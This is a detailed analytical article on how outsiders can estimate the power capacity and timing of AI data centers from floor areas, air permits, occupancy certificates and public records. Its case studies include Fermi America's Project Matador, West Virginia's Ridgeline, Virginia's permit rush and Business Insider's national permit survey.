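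The Abilene ratio is likely to overestimate the power of older cloud data centers. Virginia Conservation Network puts a typical data-center building in Virginia at 60 to 90 MW. If such a building had the floor area of a single Abilene building, it would use only about 125 to 185 watts per square foot, and the Abilene ratio would overestimate its power by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. Buildings in Virginia vary in size, so this comparison only illustrates the risk.

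Microsoft's new plans in Mount Pleasant cover 8.7 million square feet, which would give a capacity of 1.1 to 5.3 GW at ratios of 125 to 609 watts per square foot. The ratio depends on how tightly the owner packs the servers, how much power each one needs, and how much of the building holds offices, storage or electrical rooms. A site plan may show the offices but rarely shows the rest.

Floor area is more useful for catching large errors, such as the 1.5 GW that Epoch AI's cooling model first gave for Microsoft's Wisconsin data center. Even if that power were spread over all 1.11 million square feet in the approved site plan, it would come to about 1,350 watts per square foot, more than four times the figure for Abilene's first eight buildings.

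Extrapolating between copies of one design is also reasonable. The entries for Abilene's first eight buildings list nearly identical floor areas, and the full fit-outs all cost $384 million, so anyone with a good power estimate for one building could multiply it by the number of matching entries. The floor area changed to 738,382 square feet at building 9, which was a clear sign that the estimate should not be extended to it.

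### Which record marks the start of operation?

The best local record is usually the certificate of occupancy for the fitted-out data halls. A certificate for the shell can come months earlier, when the building has no servers and little of its electrical equipment. Building departments may also issue temporary certificates or approve a building one part at a time, so an outsider should check which rooms each certificate covers. The date of the final electrical inspection is also useful, because large numbers of servers can't run before the permanent wiring is ready.

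Abilene's first building shows why it matters to separate the shell from the fit-out. The register lists completion dates of May 30, 2025, for the shell and September 15 for the fit-out. Epoch AI judged that one building was fully operational by September 26, which is much closer to the fit-out date.

The register's dates are only the developer's estimates, though, and some contradict each other. The entry for Building 7's fit-out describes work inside an "existing" shell, but lists a start date a week before the shell's and a completion date more than six months before the shell's. The Texas Administrative Code's *Owner Responsibilities* requires an owner to report a new completion date to the accessibility specialist, who can update the public entry, but an outsider can't assume that this has happened. The status field isn't a reliable guide to progress either. Building 1's fit-out is still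 marked "Review Complete", which refers to the plans, long after the building began running.

Even an accurate completion date may come well before full use. Microsoft (2023) noted on its Mount Pleasant schedule that the end of construction does not indicate when the data center will operate. According to Epoch AI, Vantage's late 2026 delivery date for the first building at the Shackelford County site near Abilene is when the tenant receives the building, which it must then bring into full operation. The Haskell County agreement uses a more misleading term. Crusoe must send the county a certificate when a phase reaches "Commercial Operations", but the agreement defines this as substantially complete construction, so the company could send the certificate before any servers are running.

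## How well do permits predict what will be built, and when?

An air permit allows but does not require its holder to build a power plant or a row of generators. Crusoe's tax agreement with Haskell County likewise lets the company withdraw. Some permitted sites become data centers within a year or two, while others stay empty. Fermi America, a Texas developer, got a permit for about 6 GW of gas generation in February 2026. The first customer it announced, six months later, had agreed to lease 222 MW.

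### Why developers get permits they may not use

A developer can apply for a permit long before it has the money to build. An application can take engineers and consultants months to prepare, but it costs little compared with the equipment it describes. In December 2025, Crusoe ordered 29 turbines, totaling 1.21 GW, from the aircraft company Boom Supersonic for $1.25 billion, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of on-site power by Thomas, the head of Cleanview. At that price, the turbines for a 6 GW plant would cost about $6.2 billion.

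A developer has reasons to apply for the largest plant it might want. If it asks for too few turbines, it may have to go through air modeling and public comment again, and a large permit may help it attract customers who need power soon. Developers who want to stay on minor permits have a reason to apply for less. So a permit may cover much more or much less than the developer will build, and the agency can amend it later in either case.

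Under the federal regulation on major permits in clean-air areas, the right to build expires if the owner doesn't commence construction within 18 months, stops work for 18 months or more, or doesn't finish within a reasonable time. Minor permits can have a similar condition, as VA2's does in Virginia.

The EPA may extend the federal 18-month deadline for starting construction if the owner shows that an extension is justified. If the agency has approved a project in phases, each phase has its own 18 months from its approved start date, so the permit for a late phase can remain valid for years. The owner can also "commence" construction without breaking ground, by signing a construction contract that it couldn't cancel without substantial loss. State programs can set different terms, so researchers need to check the expiry condition in each permit.

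### Fermi America's 6 GW permit

Fermi's Project Matador is a planned campus near Amarillo, on land leased from the Texas Tech University System. The company wants to power it with gas, nuclear, solar and batteries. It sold shares to the public in October 2025, before it had any revenue or a contracted tenant, and began clearing land the same month. In November a prospective tenant agreed to provide $150 million in funding but withdrew in December, according to Cleanview's *Fermi America (Project Matador)*.

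Fermi paused construction while it waited for its air permit, which TCEQ granted on February 25, 2026. According to Modern Power Systems' *Final clean air permit secured for worlds second largest private power grid*, Fermi needed the permit before it could begin the "vertical phase" of building its power plant. Sixteen days after the approval, Fermi was planning to apply for a permit for another 5 GW (Zuberi, 2026, *Fermi America to File Additional 5GW Clean Air Permit in Texas*), although it still had no tenant.

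The missing permit was not the main obstacle. Cleanview found no data center buildings in satellite images from April, and the site looked essentially as it had in February. At about the same stage, six months after groundbreaking, Crusoe's Abilene campus had a finished building shell. Fermi's chief financial officer had told investors in March that further construction would wait for a definitive tenant agreement and financing. Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026) adds that tenants typically design the cooling systems, and that Fermi's builders couldn't proceed until someone had settled that design.

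Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that by mid-2026 there had been no noticeable construction on Fermi's project for months, although Fermi's website described it as under construction. Fermi had also dropped its target of bringing about 1.1 GW online by the end of the year.

The project has made only a little progress since then. On June 30 Fermi announced a contract with Primoris Energy Services to build the "balance of plant" (the rest of the power station) for its first six Siemens turbines. The contract covers engineering, procurement and construction, according to Holland & Knight (2026), the law firm that advised Fermi. In August Fermi announced its first tenant, TensorWave, a startup that rents out AI computing. The lease runs for an initial 15 years and should bring in about $6.5 billion, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises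 TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease*.

TensorWave's lawyers call the lease binding, but on September 22 TensorWave and Fermi postponed its closing to October 31 while they continued to discuss a guaranty (Fermi, 2026). At the end of October, The Gilmer Mirror's *Rick Perry loses reelection to board of Fermi* (2026) reported that Fermi was still struggling to find a major tenant, which had helped push its share price more than 90 percent below its peak.

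The size of Project Matador depends heavily on how firm a commitment one looks for:

| What the figure covers | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|
| Whole campus, as planned in March 2026 | About 17,000 |
| Gas generation in the February 2026 air permit | About 6,000 |
| Gas equipment bought, leased or under a letter of intent | About 1,940 |
| The same, without the letter of intent | About 840 |
| Facility power in the first phase of TensorWave's lease | 222 |

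The permit is 27 times as large as the 222 MW first phase of TensorWave's lease. TensorWave has expansion rights, so the lease may grow, but an outsider could not have predicted so small a start from the permit.

Even the 840 MW may be somewhat high. It includes 478 MW for a plant built around the six Siemens turbines, but Cleanview estimates that the plant would produce a little over 400 MW at Amarillo's elevation. In March, Fermi's chief financial officer also warned that the company might have to surrender turbines to preserve cash.

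The permit was no better at predicting timing. Fermi originally told investors that it would finish its first million square feet by April 2026. In Abilene, Crusoe worked around the clock and took 13 months to get from the start of vertical construction to a running building. At that pace, a Fermi building that began to rise in November 2026 would start running in December 2027. Under the federal 18-month rule, Fermi would have to commence construction of its power plant by late August 2027, although the Primoris contract may already count as commencing construction for the first six turbines.

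### Ridgeline's unnamed customer

Fermi's plans for a data center are public, but in West Virginia, a company called Fundamental Data got a permit for a power plant without identifying in its application who would use the electricity. The plant, part of a project named Ridgeline, would be near Thomas, in Tucker County. EconoTimes' *West Virginia Permit Covers Turbine Plant, Not Data Center Operations* (2026) reports that the state issued the permit on August 15, 2025, and noted in its review that the application left out data center operations.

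The company describes Ridgeline as a project for AI, cloud computing and business systems. *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia* (Patel, 2026) puts the whole proposal at 5 GW. The permit allows three diesel tanks of 10 million gallons each for backup fuel, which suggests a customer that can't tolerate interruptions. A data center would fit that description, but the tanks don't show how large it would be or whether anyone has agreed to use it.

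Ridgeline's long public record has not resolved this. The state received 1,605 written comments on the plant, most of them opposed. Its Air Quality Board upheld the permit in February 2026. In August, an appeals court disposed of two challenges, but the opponents planned to go to the state's highest court. Regulators also cleared a challenge that month over whether the company controlled the site. The paperwork could make the project look more advanced than it was. On June 30, ten months after getting its permit, Fundamental Data told state officials that Ridgeline remained conceptual.

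Local files may not supply the missing details either. A 2025 West Virginia law bars counties and cities from applying zoning and land-use rules to data centers that the state certifies as "high-impact", and to special districts for on-site power. If Ridgeline qualifies, the company may not have to describe its buildings at a rezoning hearing. The permit's deadline could be more useful. If the permit has the usual 18-month limit, Fundamental Data must start construction or seek an extension by mid-February 2027, unless the litigation changes the date.

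### National totals on paper and on the ground

Projects like these help explain why national totals of planned power are so large. Global Energy Monitor counted 189 GW of gas-fired capacity in development for data centers in mid-2026. Its "in development" category covers plants that companies have only announced, plants whose developers are still seeking permits or financing, and plants under construction. Crusoe's 41 pending turbines in Abilene are in the second group.

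Thomas counted about 90 GW at 59 data centers that plan to generate their own power. This count includes fuel cells as well as turbines and engines, and plants that already run as well as proposals. It draws on permits, company and utility filings, press releases and satellite images, and it divides the capacity by the status of the power plant:

| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
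| Announced | 33 | 53,291 |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 |

Permitted capacity was 16 times operating capacity. Permits also weren't a reliable early sign of operating capacity. Three quarters of the capacity at the four operating projects belongs to xAI, which relied mostly on temporary turbines without air permits. A forecast based only on permits would have included Fermi's 6 GW and missed most of the capacity that was running.

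Thomas expects total operating on-site power capacity to reach about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. The upper figure assumes that every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule, and the lower one assumes that many run late. Even 13 GW would be only about 14 percent of the planned 90 GW. Some of the rest is due later. Homer City in Pennsylvania, for example, is expected to produce its first power in 2027 but probably won't finish its 4.5 GW until 2029.

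The range for 2027 is wide partly because it depends heavily on two Stargate projects, Jupiter in New Mexico and Frontier in Shackelford County, Texas, which together are planned to have about 5 GW of on-site power. New Mexico blocked the gas pipeline that was to supply Jupiter, and the project had not begun vertical construction by April 2026.

The forecast also uses "under construction" differently from the table. The table includes about 1.1 GW of power plants under construction, while the forecast lists about 7.8 GW under "projects under construction", where the term refers to the whole data center. Frontier is in that group because five of its buildings were going up, although satellite images showed no generating equipment yet. The group even includes 840 MW of Crusoe turbines destined for "Stargate Abilene or other sites". Quoting the 7.8 GW as power plants under construction would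 overstate the total about sevenfold.

A project can also have a customer but no permit. In September 2025, Microsoft signed a $17.4 billion contract for computing at a data center that the cloud company Nebius runs in Vineland, New Jersey. Nebius was to deliver the computing in nine stages, seven of which depend on a 400 MW gas plant. By mid-2026, it was still struggling to get an air permit for that plant. Vineland was still more likely than Project Matador to be completed early. Thomas thought it could bring 300 to 400 MW online before the end of 2026, though the permit problem made this significantly uncertain.

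### Virginia's rush to file

The date of an application can mislead as much as its size. In April 2026 Virginia adopted a law that requires stronger pollution standards for data centers' diesel generators. Developers could still use the older, cheaper standards if they applied before July 1. Nineteen applications, covering 2.8 GW of generators, met the deadline, and Oil & Gas Watch found that nearly two thirds of them arrived in the last two weeks of June.

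A chart of applications by month would therefore show a surge in June and probably a drop in July, even if developers' construction plans hadn't changed. AVAIO Digital applied earlier for Project Hercules, the largest of the new campuses. It filed for 280 generators totaling 840 MW on April 9, the day after the governor signed the law. AVAIO must have been preparing the application before then, since describing that many generators and calculating their emissions takes more than a day. But the filing date probably reflects the new law more than the site's readiness.

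Twelve of the 19 applications in the rush were for expansions, including 187 generators at VA3, a Vantage data center across the road from VA2. A company with a data center already running is more likely to use its permit than one that has yet to break ground, so the rush doesn't mean that the applications are speculative. But the expansions account for only 980 MW. The seven applications for new campuses total almost 1.8 GW, and Project Hercules alone makes up nearly half of that.

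A deadline can also produce an application that understates what will be built. Google's application for Project Skye in Chesterfield County, filed a day before the new standards took effect, covers only one building, and the generators for any others will have to meet those standards. The local debate was still going on when Google filed. Eight weeks later, residents packed a county supervisors' meeting about the company's proposed data centers.

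An outsider can partly infer how a developer means to use its generators from the standard it chose, because only generators that meet the new standards could run outside emergencies and testing. Developers who hurried to file gave up that flexibility for cheaper equipment, so they probably want the generators only as backup.

A researcher will have to follow the 19 projects for longer to find out which will be built. If Virginia DEQ gives them the same 18-month condition as VA2, a permit issued in December 2026 would lapse in June 2028 unless the developer had started building or obtained an extension.

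### Telling a live permit from a speculative one

The best evidence that a developer will use its permit usually lies outside the permit. Some of it is much stronger than the rest:

| Evidence | Weaker form | Stronger form |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Letter of intent or unnamed tenant | Completed lease with guaranteed payments |
| Generating equipment | Letter of intent, or an order with no stated destination | Contract to install it at the site, or equipment in place |
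| Fuel and grid connection | Proposed pipeline or substation | Approved pipeline or finished substation |
| Construction | Cleared land | Foundations and walls |
| Permit file | Request for more time | Notice that construction has begun |

Whether a project has a customer is most useful for predicting if it will be built when the developer plans to rent out the site, because lenders want to know who will pay for it. It is less useful for companies such as xAI and Meta, which build data centers for their own use. For their projects, an outsider has to rely more on evidence of equipment and construction.

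An equipment order is weaker evidence that a site will be built than it seems, because the developer can move the turbines to another site or sell them. Homer City expected its first turbines in June 2026 but had not announced an anchor tenant. A contract to install specific turbines at a specific site is stronger evidence, because the developer would lose much of the money spent on foundations, pipes and wiring if it left.

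Satellite images are the quickest way to check whether a permitted project is being built. Land clearing alone is weak evidence, as Project Matador showed, and a site with no further work six months after clearing is probably waiting for a customer, money or a permit. An analyst should check the buildings and the power plant separately, since Frontier's buildings went up before its engines arrived. Images show progress earlier than an occupancy certificate does, but they give a less exact completion date.

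A large permit can also cover some capacity that is moving toward construction and some that is speculative. Fermi has a construction contract for six turbines and a first customer that would need about half their output under its lease. It has neither a customer nor firm equipment orders for most of the remaining 5.5 GW or so in its permit.

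## How quickly and how completely can an outsider obtain the records?

Anyone following a project like Fermi's has to go back to its permit file repeatedly, because new notices and amendments can appear for years. In Texas, a researcher can often read much of the file online within minutes. In other states it may take weeks to get similar documents, and the generator sizes may be missing. There are four main routes:

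| Route | Speed | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's online file | Minutes, for someone who has the site's name or number | Free | Often the application and permit, with full equipment details |
| Published list | Minutes | Free | Many sites, but usually only names, places and dates |
| Public records request | Days to months | Often nothing for one file, more for a large search | Whatever the agency holds, except what the law lets it withhold |
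| Documents from courts or campaigners | Depends on the dispute | Usually free | A few contested sites, sometimes in great detail |

Much of what outsiders know about xAI's turbines in Southaven and VoltaGrid's engines in San Antonio comes from lawsuits and campaigners. Outsiders can't count on having such sources, though, because they exist only where someone has fought the project.

### Online files in Texas and Mississippi

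Texas posts files for sites that need a federal operating permit. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes finding 312 pages there about the Stargate campus in Abilene.

The cover letter of Microsoft's *Abbreviated Application for Title V Operating Permit* describes a complex on Rogers Road in San Antonio with 73 emergency diesel generators. It also gives the site's registration number and the state's identification numbers for the company and the facility, which a researcher can use to find related files. Searching by these numbers is more reliable than searching by street name, because Vantage also has a San Antonio campus called Rogers Road.

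An online file is quick to read but can be slow to find. Three people at Cleanview spent most of a summer building their first list of about 500 planned data centers. They went through hundreds of environmental files from Texas, Virginia and California, along with company websites, investor presentations and local news. A project found in a permit sometimes led them to 20 more on the developer's website.

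New projects are easier to notice in Mississippi, where the Department of Environmental Quality's *Permit Activity Search* lists recent applications and decisions by county, with the date of each. A version from late November 2026 goes back about four weeks. On October 26, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech applied for a construction permit for "Project Mitchell" in Southaven. On November 17, a project called Prado AI Chickasaw Campus applied for a permit to discharge water in Okolona.

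Neither entry is for an air permit or gives a figure in megawatts. The construction permit is a general permit for rainwater runoff from a building site. But a builder needs it before moving much earth, so it can be an early sign of a project whose generators aren't yet in any file.

Suppliers' permits can also help identify a project. In the same four weeks, one company got approval for a concrete plant named "AWS JAN 200" in Ridgeland, and another applied for one named "AWS", short for Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, in Canton. The Ridgeland plant almost certainly serves Amazon's own project there, which is listed as "Atlas JAN 200 Phase II", because they share a town and the "JAN 200" label.

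Because the list covers such a short period, a researcher has to check it at least monthly and save copies. The list would not have shown xAI's temporary turbines arriving in Southaven, because they had no air permits.

### What changes on Virginia's list

Virginia's list of data center permits covers many more years than Mississippi's but leaves out applications. At VA2, the Vantage site in Sterling, the final permit came six months after the application, so someone who relied on the list would not have learned of the turbines until then.

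Comparing two versions of Virginia DEQ's list shows how much a single copy can miss. The list had 177 entries on November 14, 2024, and 195 on September 8, 2026. Between those dates, the agency added 30 sites and removed 12. About 50 other entries changed because the site had received a newer permit.

The number of entries rose by only 10 percent, while the number of permitted generators in the state rose by more than 60 percent. Much of the growth must therefore have come from larger new sites and amended permits for old ones. A researcher who counted entries would have missed most of it.

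The list also tends to drop a permit when a new one replaces it. For a Digital Realty site in and around Manassas (registration number 74262), the first list shows a permit dated September 20, 2024, and the second shows one dated June 24, 2026. A letter from Virginia DEQ shows that the agency issued another permit on August 29, 2025, which appears on neither list. A researcher would need all three permits to reconstruct how the site grew.

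Site names also change, but the registration number stays the same. The 2024 list called this site "Brick Plant Data Center", and the 2026 list gives the names of two companies instead. Another site in Loudoun County went from "LC-1 and LC-2 Data Centers" to a string of names that includes Iskander, Jamshid, Kaveh and Lohrasp Ventures. Two sites can also share a name. In 2024 the county had two called VA2, one belonging to Vantage and the other to NTT.

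The list has some errors and gaps. A Bank of America site in Henrico County has a permit dated February 2021 but was missing from the 2024 list. The date on one Amazon permit changed from May 8, 2014, to May 8, 2024, which looks like a corrected typing error. The 12 sites that disappeared from the list include a university building and a federal satellite station. The agency doesn't explain why they were removed, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a data center has closed.

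### How long can an agency take to answer?

For anything missing from its list, Virginia DEQ tells readers to file a request under the state's Freedom of Information Act. Other states have similar laws, with different deadlines and charges:

| State | Deadline | Possible delay | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 5 working days | 7 more working days | Up to the actual cost, with a deposit if the estimate exceeds $200 |
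| Mississippi | 7 working days | Up to 14 working days in all, unless both sides agree to more | Up to the actual cost |
| Texas | Promptly, with 10 business days to set a date or ask the attorney general for permission to withhold | 45 business days for the attorney general's ruling | Usually 10 cents a page, plus $15 an hour for labor on larger requests |
| Ohio | A "reasonable period of time" | No fixed limit | Cost of copies |

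A routine request for one permit should take no more than two or three weeks in Virginia or Mississippi. In Texas, copying a 28-page permit like VA2's would cost $2.80. But if the Texas agency asks the attorney general whether it can withhold something, the deadlines for requesting and issuing a ruling add up to 55 business days, or 11 weeks, and the attorney general can extend that.

An agency must respond to a request by these deadlines, but it may need longer to deliver a large set of files. A narrow request is usually quicker and cheaper. A researcher who has a registration number can ask for the latest application, its equipment list and the spreadsheet of emission calculations, instead of every record about a company.

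### Business Insider's national survey

Business Insider tested how complete a collection of permits can be. It asked all 50 states and Washington, DC, for air permits covering data centers' backup generators, using the federal industry codes that describe each permit holder's business. It then compared the results with trade directories. The first version of the resulting list, published in 2025, included 1,240 sites.

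Business Insider's updated *See if there's a data center near you* (2026) lists 1,416 sites in 45 states and Washington, DC, 176 more than before the update. That increase matches the number of new data centers that received permits in 2025, the most in any year, according to Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026). The update appeared in June 2026 and covers permits through December 2025, so even the newest entries were more than five months old.

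Estimated electricity use rose much faster than the number of sites. If every permitted data center operates, the new range is 224.3 to 358.8 terawatt-hours a year, 50 percent above the previous range. Business Insider's formula, worked backward, implies that total generator capacity rose from about 68 GW to 102 GW. If the 176 new sites accounted for all the growth, they would average 194 MW of generator capacity each, compared with 55 MW for the older sites. The new sites' true average is probably lower because some older sites also expanded.

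Companies' own counts provide a partial check on whether the permit records are complete. Equinix, which rents out data center space, reported 79 data centers built or under construction at the end of 2025, while Business Insider found permits for 56. The difference of 23 may overstate how many are missing, because one permit can cover several buildings. Virginia's list, for example, has a single entry for "CU 1-4", which appears to be four Equinix buildings.

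Business Insider's count for Meta was too high. It counted 38 data centers, but Meta says it has 28 and that some of the others are offices. An office with a few servers and a backup generator can have an industry code associated with data centers. Business Insider estimates that the extra sites use only 0.2 percent of Meta's total power, so they affect the site count far more than the power estimate.

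A search by industry code can also miss data centers that belong to other kinds of organization. Virginia's list includes sites run by Visa, Freddie Mac, two health care companies and US Customs and Border Protection. A search for data center codes wouldn't find such a site if the state had coded it as a bank, hospital or government office. It could also miss gas plants that supply data centers, because their owners may have the code for electricity generation. Business Insider identified at least 20 permits for such plants.

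Some generators have no permit record. States exempt various small or emergency engines, and some Texas permits by rule don't require the owner to register. The survey found no sites in five states. These states may have few large data centers, or their exemptions or codes may hide the ones they have.

The survey is weakest for the AI campuses that produce their own power. Business Insider says xAI's Memphis complex and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana look far too small in its data because they have few permitted diesel generators. It therefore calls its electricity total an undercount. That is right for those campuses, but the formula overestimated current use in Virginia, so the national total could be wrong in either direction. The data center company QTS objected that it uses less electricity than Business Insider estimates, though those estimates project future use.

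It is hard to tell what share of all data centers the survey found, because no complete list exists. Epoch AI can better estimate its own database's coverage by comparing the computing capacity it has found with total sales of AI chips. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

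### Errors in copying the permits

A national dataset also depends on people transcribing thousands of pages correctly. *American Data Centers* (2025), a blog post that extracts the data behind Business Insider's first map, lets readers check individual records. The dataset has 99 columns, including generator types, permit years, NOx limits and reporters' notes.

The record for an Apple data center in Mesa, Arizona, gives a total of 249,715 horsepower, which Business Insider converted to 186 MW. But the notes in the same record list 69 generators rated at a total of about 357,000 horsepower, or 266 MW, and another column gives the number of generators as 51. The notes may include machines that Apple had removed or never installed, or someone may have made a mistake, and only the original permit could settle which.

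The 186 MW figure is also for engine output. At VA2's ratio of electricity to engine output, it would correspond to about 170 MW of generating capacity.

### What can a company withhold?

Some permits reach the requester with the generator capacity removed. In its first survey, Business Insider found 19 such permits in 10 states, 12 of them Google's. Those 19 would be about 1.5 percent of the sites in the survey, but they could account for a larger share of the capacity if the sites are large.

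The Clean Air Act limits such redactions. Under section 114(c), a company can ask the EPA to keep trade secrets confidential, but not "emission data". EPA (2025), which reprints the rules, defines emission data as the information needed to determine what a source emitted or what its permit allowed it to emit. This can include how fast the equipment runs. The definition also covers a general description of the source, but only as much as is needed to distinguish it from other sources.

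A 1991 EPA notice, included in the same document, lists items that the agency will release on request. They include the height and diameter of each exhaust stack, the maximum hourly operating rate and the "boiler or process design capacity", for which the notice gives the example of the most fuel a boiler can burn. The list doesn't mention a generator's make, model or electrical output, and the agency decides case by case whether to release anything not on it. A company may therefore be able to withhold a generator's electrical output while the agency releases a figure that is nearly as useful.

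For example, in one permit file, the State of Nebraska describes 51 emergency generators at a data center only as "Type 1", each able to burn 25.5 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour. VA2's generators burn about 193 gallons an hour, or roughly 26.4 million Btu, to produce 2.75 MW. At the same efficiency, each Nebraska generator would produce about 2.65 MW and the fleet about 135 MW. This calculation is much safer than working back from an annual pollution limit.

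The 1991 notice covers information that companies submit to the EPA. State agencies hold most data center files, and a request to them falls under state law, which often has its own version of the emission-data rule. Under the Clean Air Act, a company can't treat the contents of a federal operating permit as a trade secret, although parts of the application can still be confidential.

A regulator may also doubt a company's confidentiality claim and still not publish the information. In West Virginia, Fundamental Data redacted parts of its application for the Ridgeline power plant. According to the opponents' appeal, West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *Notice of Appeal* (2025), the state told the company on April 25, 2025, that the redacted material might not qualify as confidential. State rules don't protect the types and amounts of pollutants a plant discharges. The state returned the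 application as incomplete. On May 7 the company replied that the material met the legal definition of trade secrets.

The state later issued the permit. In June 2026, Reuters' *Fast tracked power plants fuel AI boom with little public scrutiny* reported that key technical details were redacted from the public documents, and that officials considered this necessary to protect confidential information. The opponents argue that without the redacted data, the public can't check the plant's combustion efficiency. The missing data would also make it harder for an outsider to estimate the plant's capacity from its emissions.

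Oregon withheld Google's generator list, while the number and total capacity of Google's generators at Project Raspberry in Virginia are public. The argument for secrecy is that an equipment list could help competitors work out how large a site will be and when it will open. But it is hard to see why a list of similar machines would be a trade secret in one state and not in another, unless something particular to the site makes it sensitive.

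### Unfamiliar names and nondisclosure agreements

Even a complete file is of little use to someone who can't connect it to a data center. Apple's Arizona permit is in the name of Platypus Development LLC. Business Insider's reporters linked it to Apple through a settlement agreement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Across the dataset, they matched roughly 740 company names to about 345 parent companies or brands.

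Meta has used Wildcat LLC, Liames LLC and other names. Liames was the name on Meta's data center in Bowling Green, Ohio, which Reuters reports was known for nearly two years as "Project Accordion". Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* concluded that another company, registered in Delaware, appeared to be a front for Meta at a 600-acre Ohio project.

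Outsiders also had little time to follow the power plant for the Bowling Green site. The Ohio Power Siting Board approved the plant, called Apollo, on February 3, 2026, less than three months after receiving plans that named Liames as the customer. The draft air permit became public only in March, after construction had started, and the state's environmental agency held a hearing in April. Someone who waited for the air permit would have learned of the plant too late to predict its construction, but before it could run.

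Nondisclosure agreements with local officials also delay access, because they can stop an official from telling residents which company is behind a project or that there are documents to ask for. In general, such an agreement can't by itself exempt a document from a public records law. Virginia Conservation Network complains that these agreements are excessive in Virginia. It also accuses data centers of pressing local governments to hide information about the data centers' effects by citing exemptions that don't apply.

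Meta told Reuters that confidentiality agreements are standard when companies choose a site, and that they don't prevent its partners from engaging with the public. A company has an ordinary commercial reason to stay anonymous while it buys land, since sellers might raise their prices if they knew who the buyer was. That reason becomes much weaker once the company owns the land and applies for permits.

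Some local governments limit secrecy to that early period. FBT Gibbons' *Confidentiality in Economic Development*, a law firm's guide, describes a trend toward ending confidentiality and publishing a summary when officials approve or announce a project. Microsoft went further in March 2026, saying after criticism in Wisconsin that it would stop using nondisclosure agreements nationwide.

### Ohio's short-lived confidentiality law

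For six months in 2026, Ohio officials could face criminal charges for disclosing information that a data center company had given them to get a tax break. The provision was part of House Bill 184, which began as a bill about payments to college athletes. Lawmakers passed the final version on November 19, 2025, the governor signed it a month later, and it took effect on March 20, 2026 (Ohio House, *House Bill 184*).

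The Ohio General Assembly's *Substitute House Bill Number 184* made confidential any information that an applicant for or recipient of economic development assistance submitted to a county, city, township, port authority or tax incentive review council, and anything officials derived from it. The provision doesn't mention data centers.

The provision itself set no penalty. *Economic Development Project Information Now Confidential*, an analysis by the Ohio law firm Bricker, explains that officials instead risked prosecution under the state's ethics law, which makes it a first-degree misdemeanor to disclose confidential information without authorization. The firm warned that an official could be liable merely for explaining an application's contents to a resident. It listed companies' names, maps and draft agreements among the information that officials now had to protect, at least until another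 law required disclosure.

In *Ohio Law Muddling Transparency Must Be Fixed* (2026), the Franklin County Auditor in Columbus questioned whether the office could still publish its detailed annual report on tax incentives or keep its online incentive database.

The law probably had little direct effect on air permits, because it didn't cover information that companies submitted to state agencies. It was more likely to affect local records. Its text wasn't limited to the application for assistance, so a cautious township might have withheld the site plan of any company that was also seeking a tax break.

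Ohio has since removed most of the restriction. Lawmakers adopted House Bill 479 on June 10, 2026, and it took effect on September 23. Ohio Revised Code's *Section 9.66* (2026) now protects only "individualized compensation and payroll information" and anything derived from it. CCAO's *House Bill 479* (2026), a bulletin from the state's association of county commissioners, says the change restores the normal records law for most economic development files.

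FBT Gibbons' *Ohio HB 479 to Narrow Confidentiality Rules for Economic Development Assistance* (2026) notes that officials must still decide whether other documents, such as reports on whether a company has met its promises, contain information derived from payroll data. That could affect access to a report on how many jobs a data center created, but it is unlikely to hide the site's boundaries, buildings or power supply.

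### The United Kingdom and Ireland

British and Irish records are less scattered than American ones. Local planning authorities in both countries usually post applications online with drawings and consultants' reports. One agency handles permits for large generator fleets across England, and another does so across the Republic of Ireland. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own regulators.

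England and Ireland also base their main threshold on the size of the equipment instead of its annual emissions. Under the rules in force in 2025, a data center there needed a full industrial permit if its generators could together burn fuel at a rate of 50 MW or more. Seven generators like VA2's would be enough. An operator can't avoid the permit by promising to run the generators for only a few hours. Smaller sites may have simpler permits, and for those the planning file may be the better source.

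Britain and Ireland also have laws specifically on access to environmental information. A British authority normally has 20 working days to answer a request, or 40 if the request is large and complex. An Irish authority has one month, or two in complex cases. Neither can use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions.

The megawatts in these permits usually measure the heat in the fuel, and American readers could mistake them for electrical output. At VA2's efficiency, generators that burn 50 MW of fuel would produce only about 18 MW of electricity.
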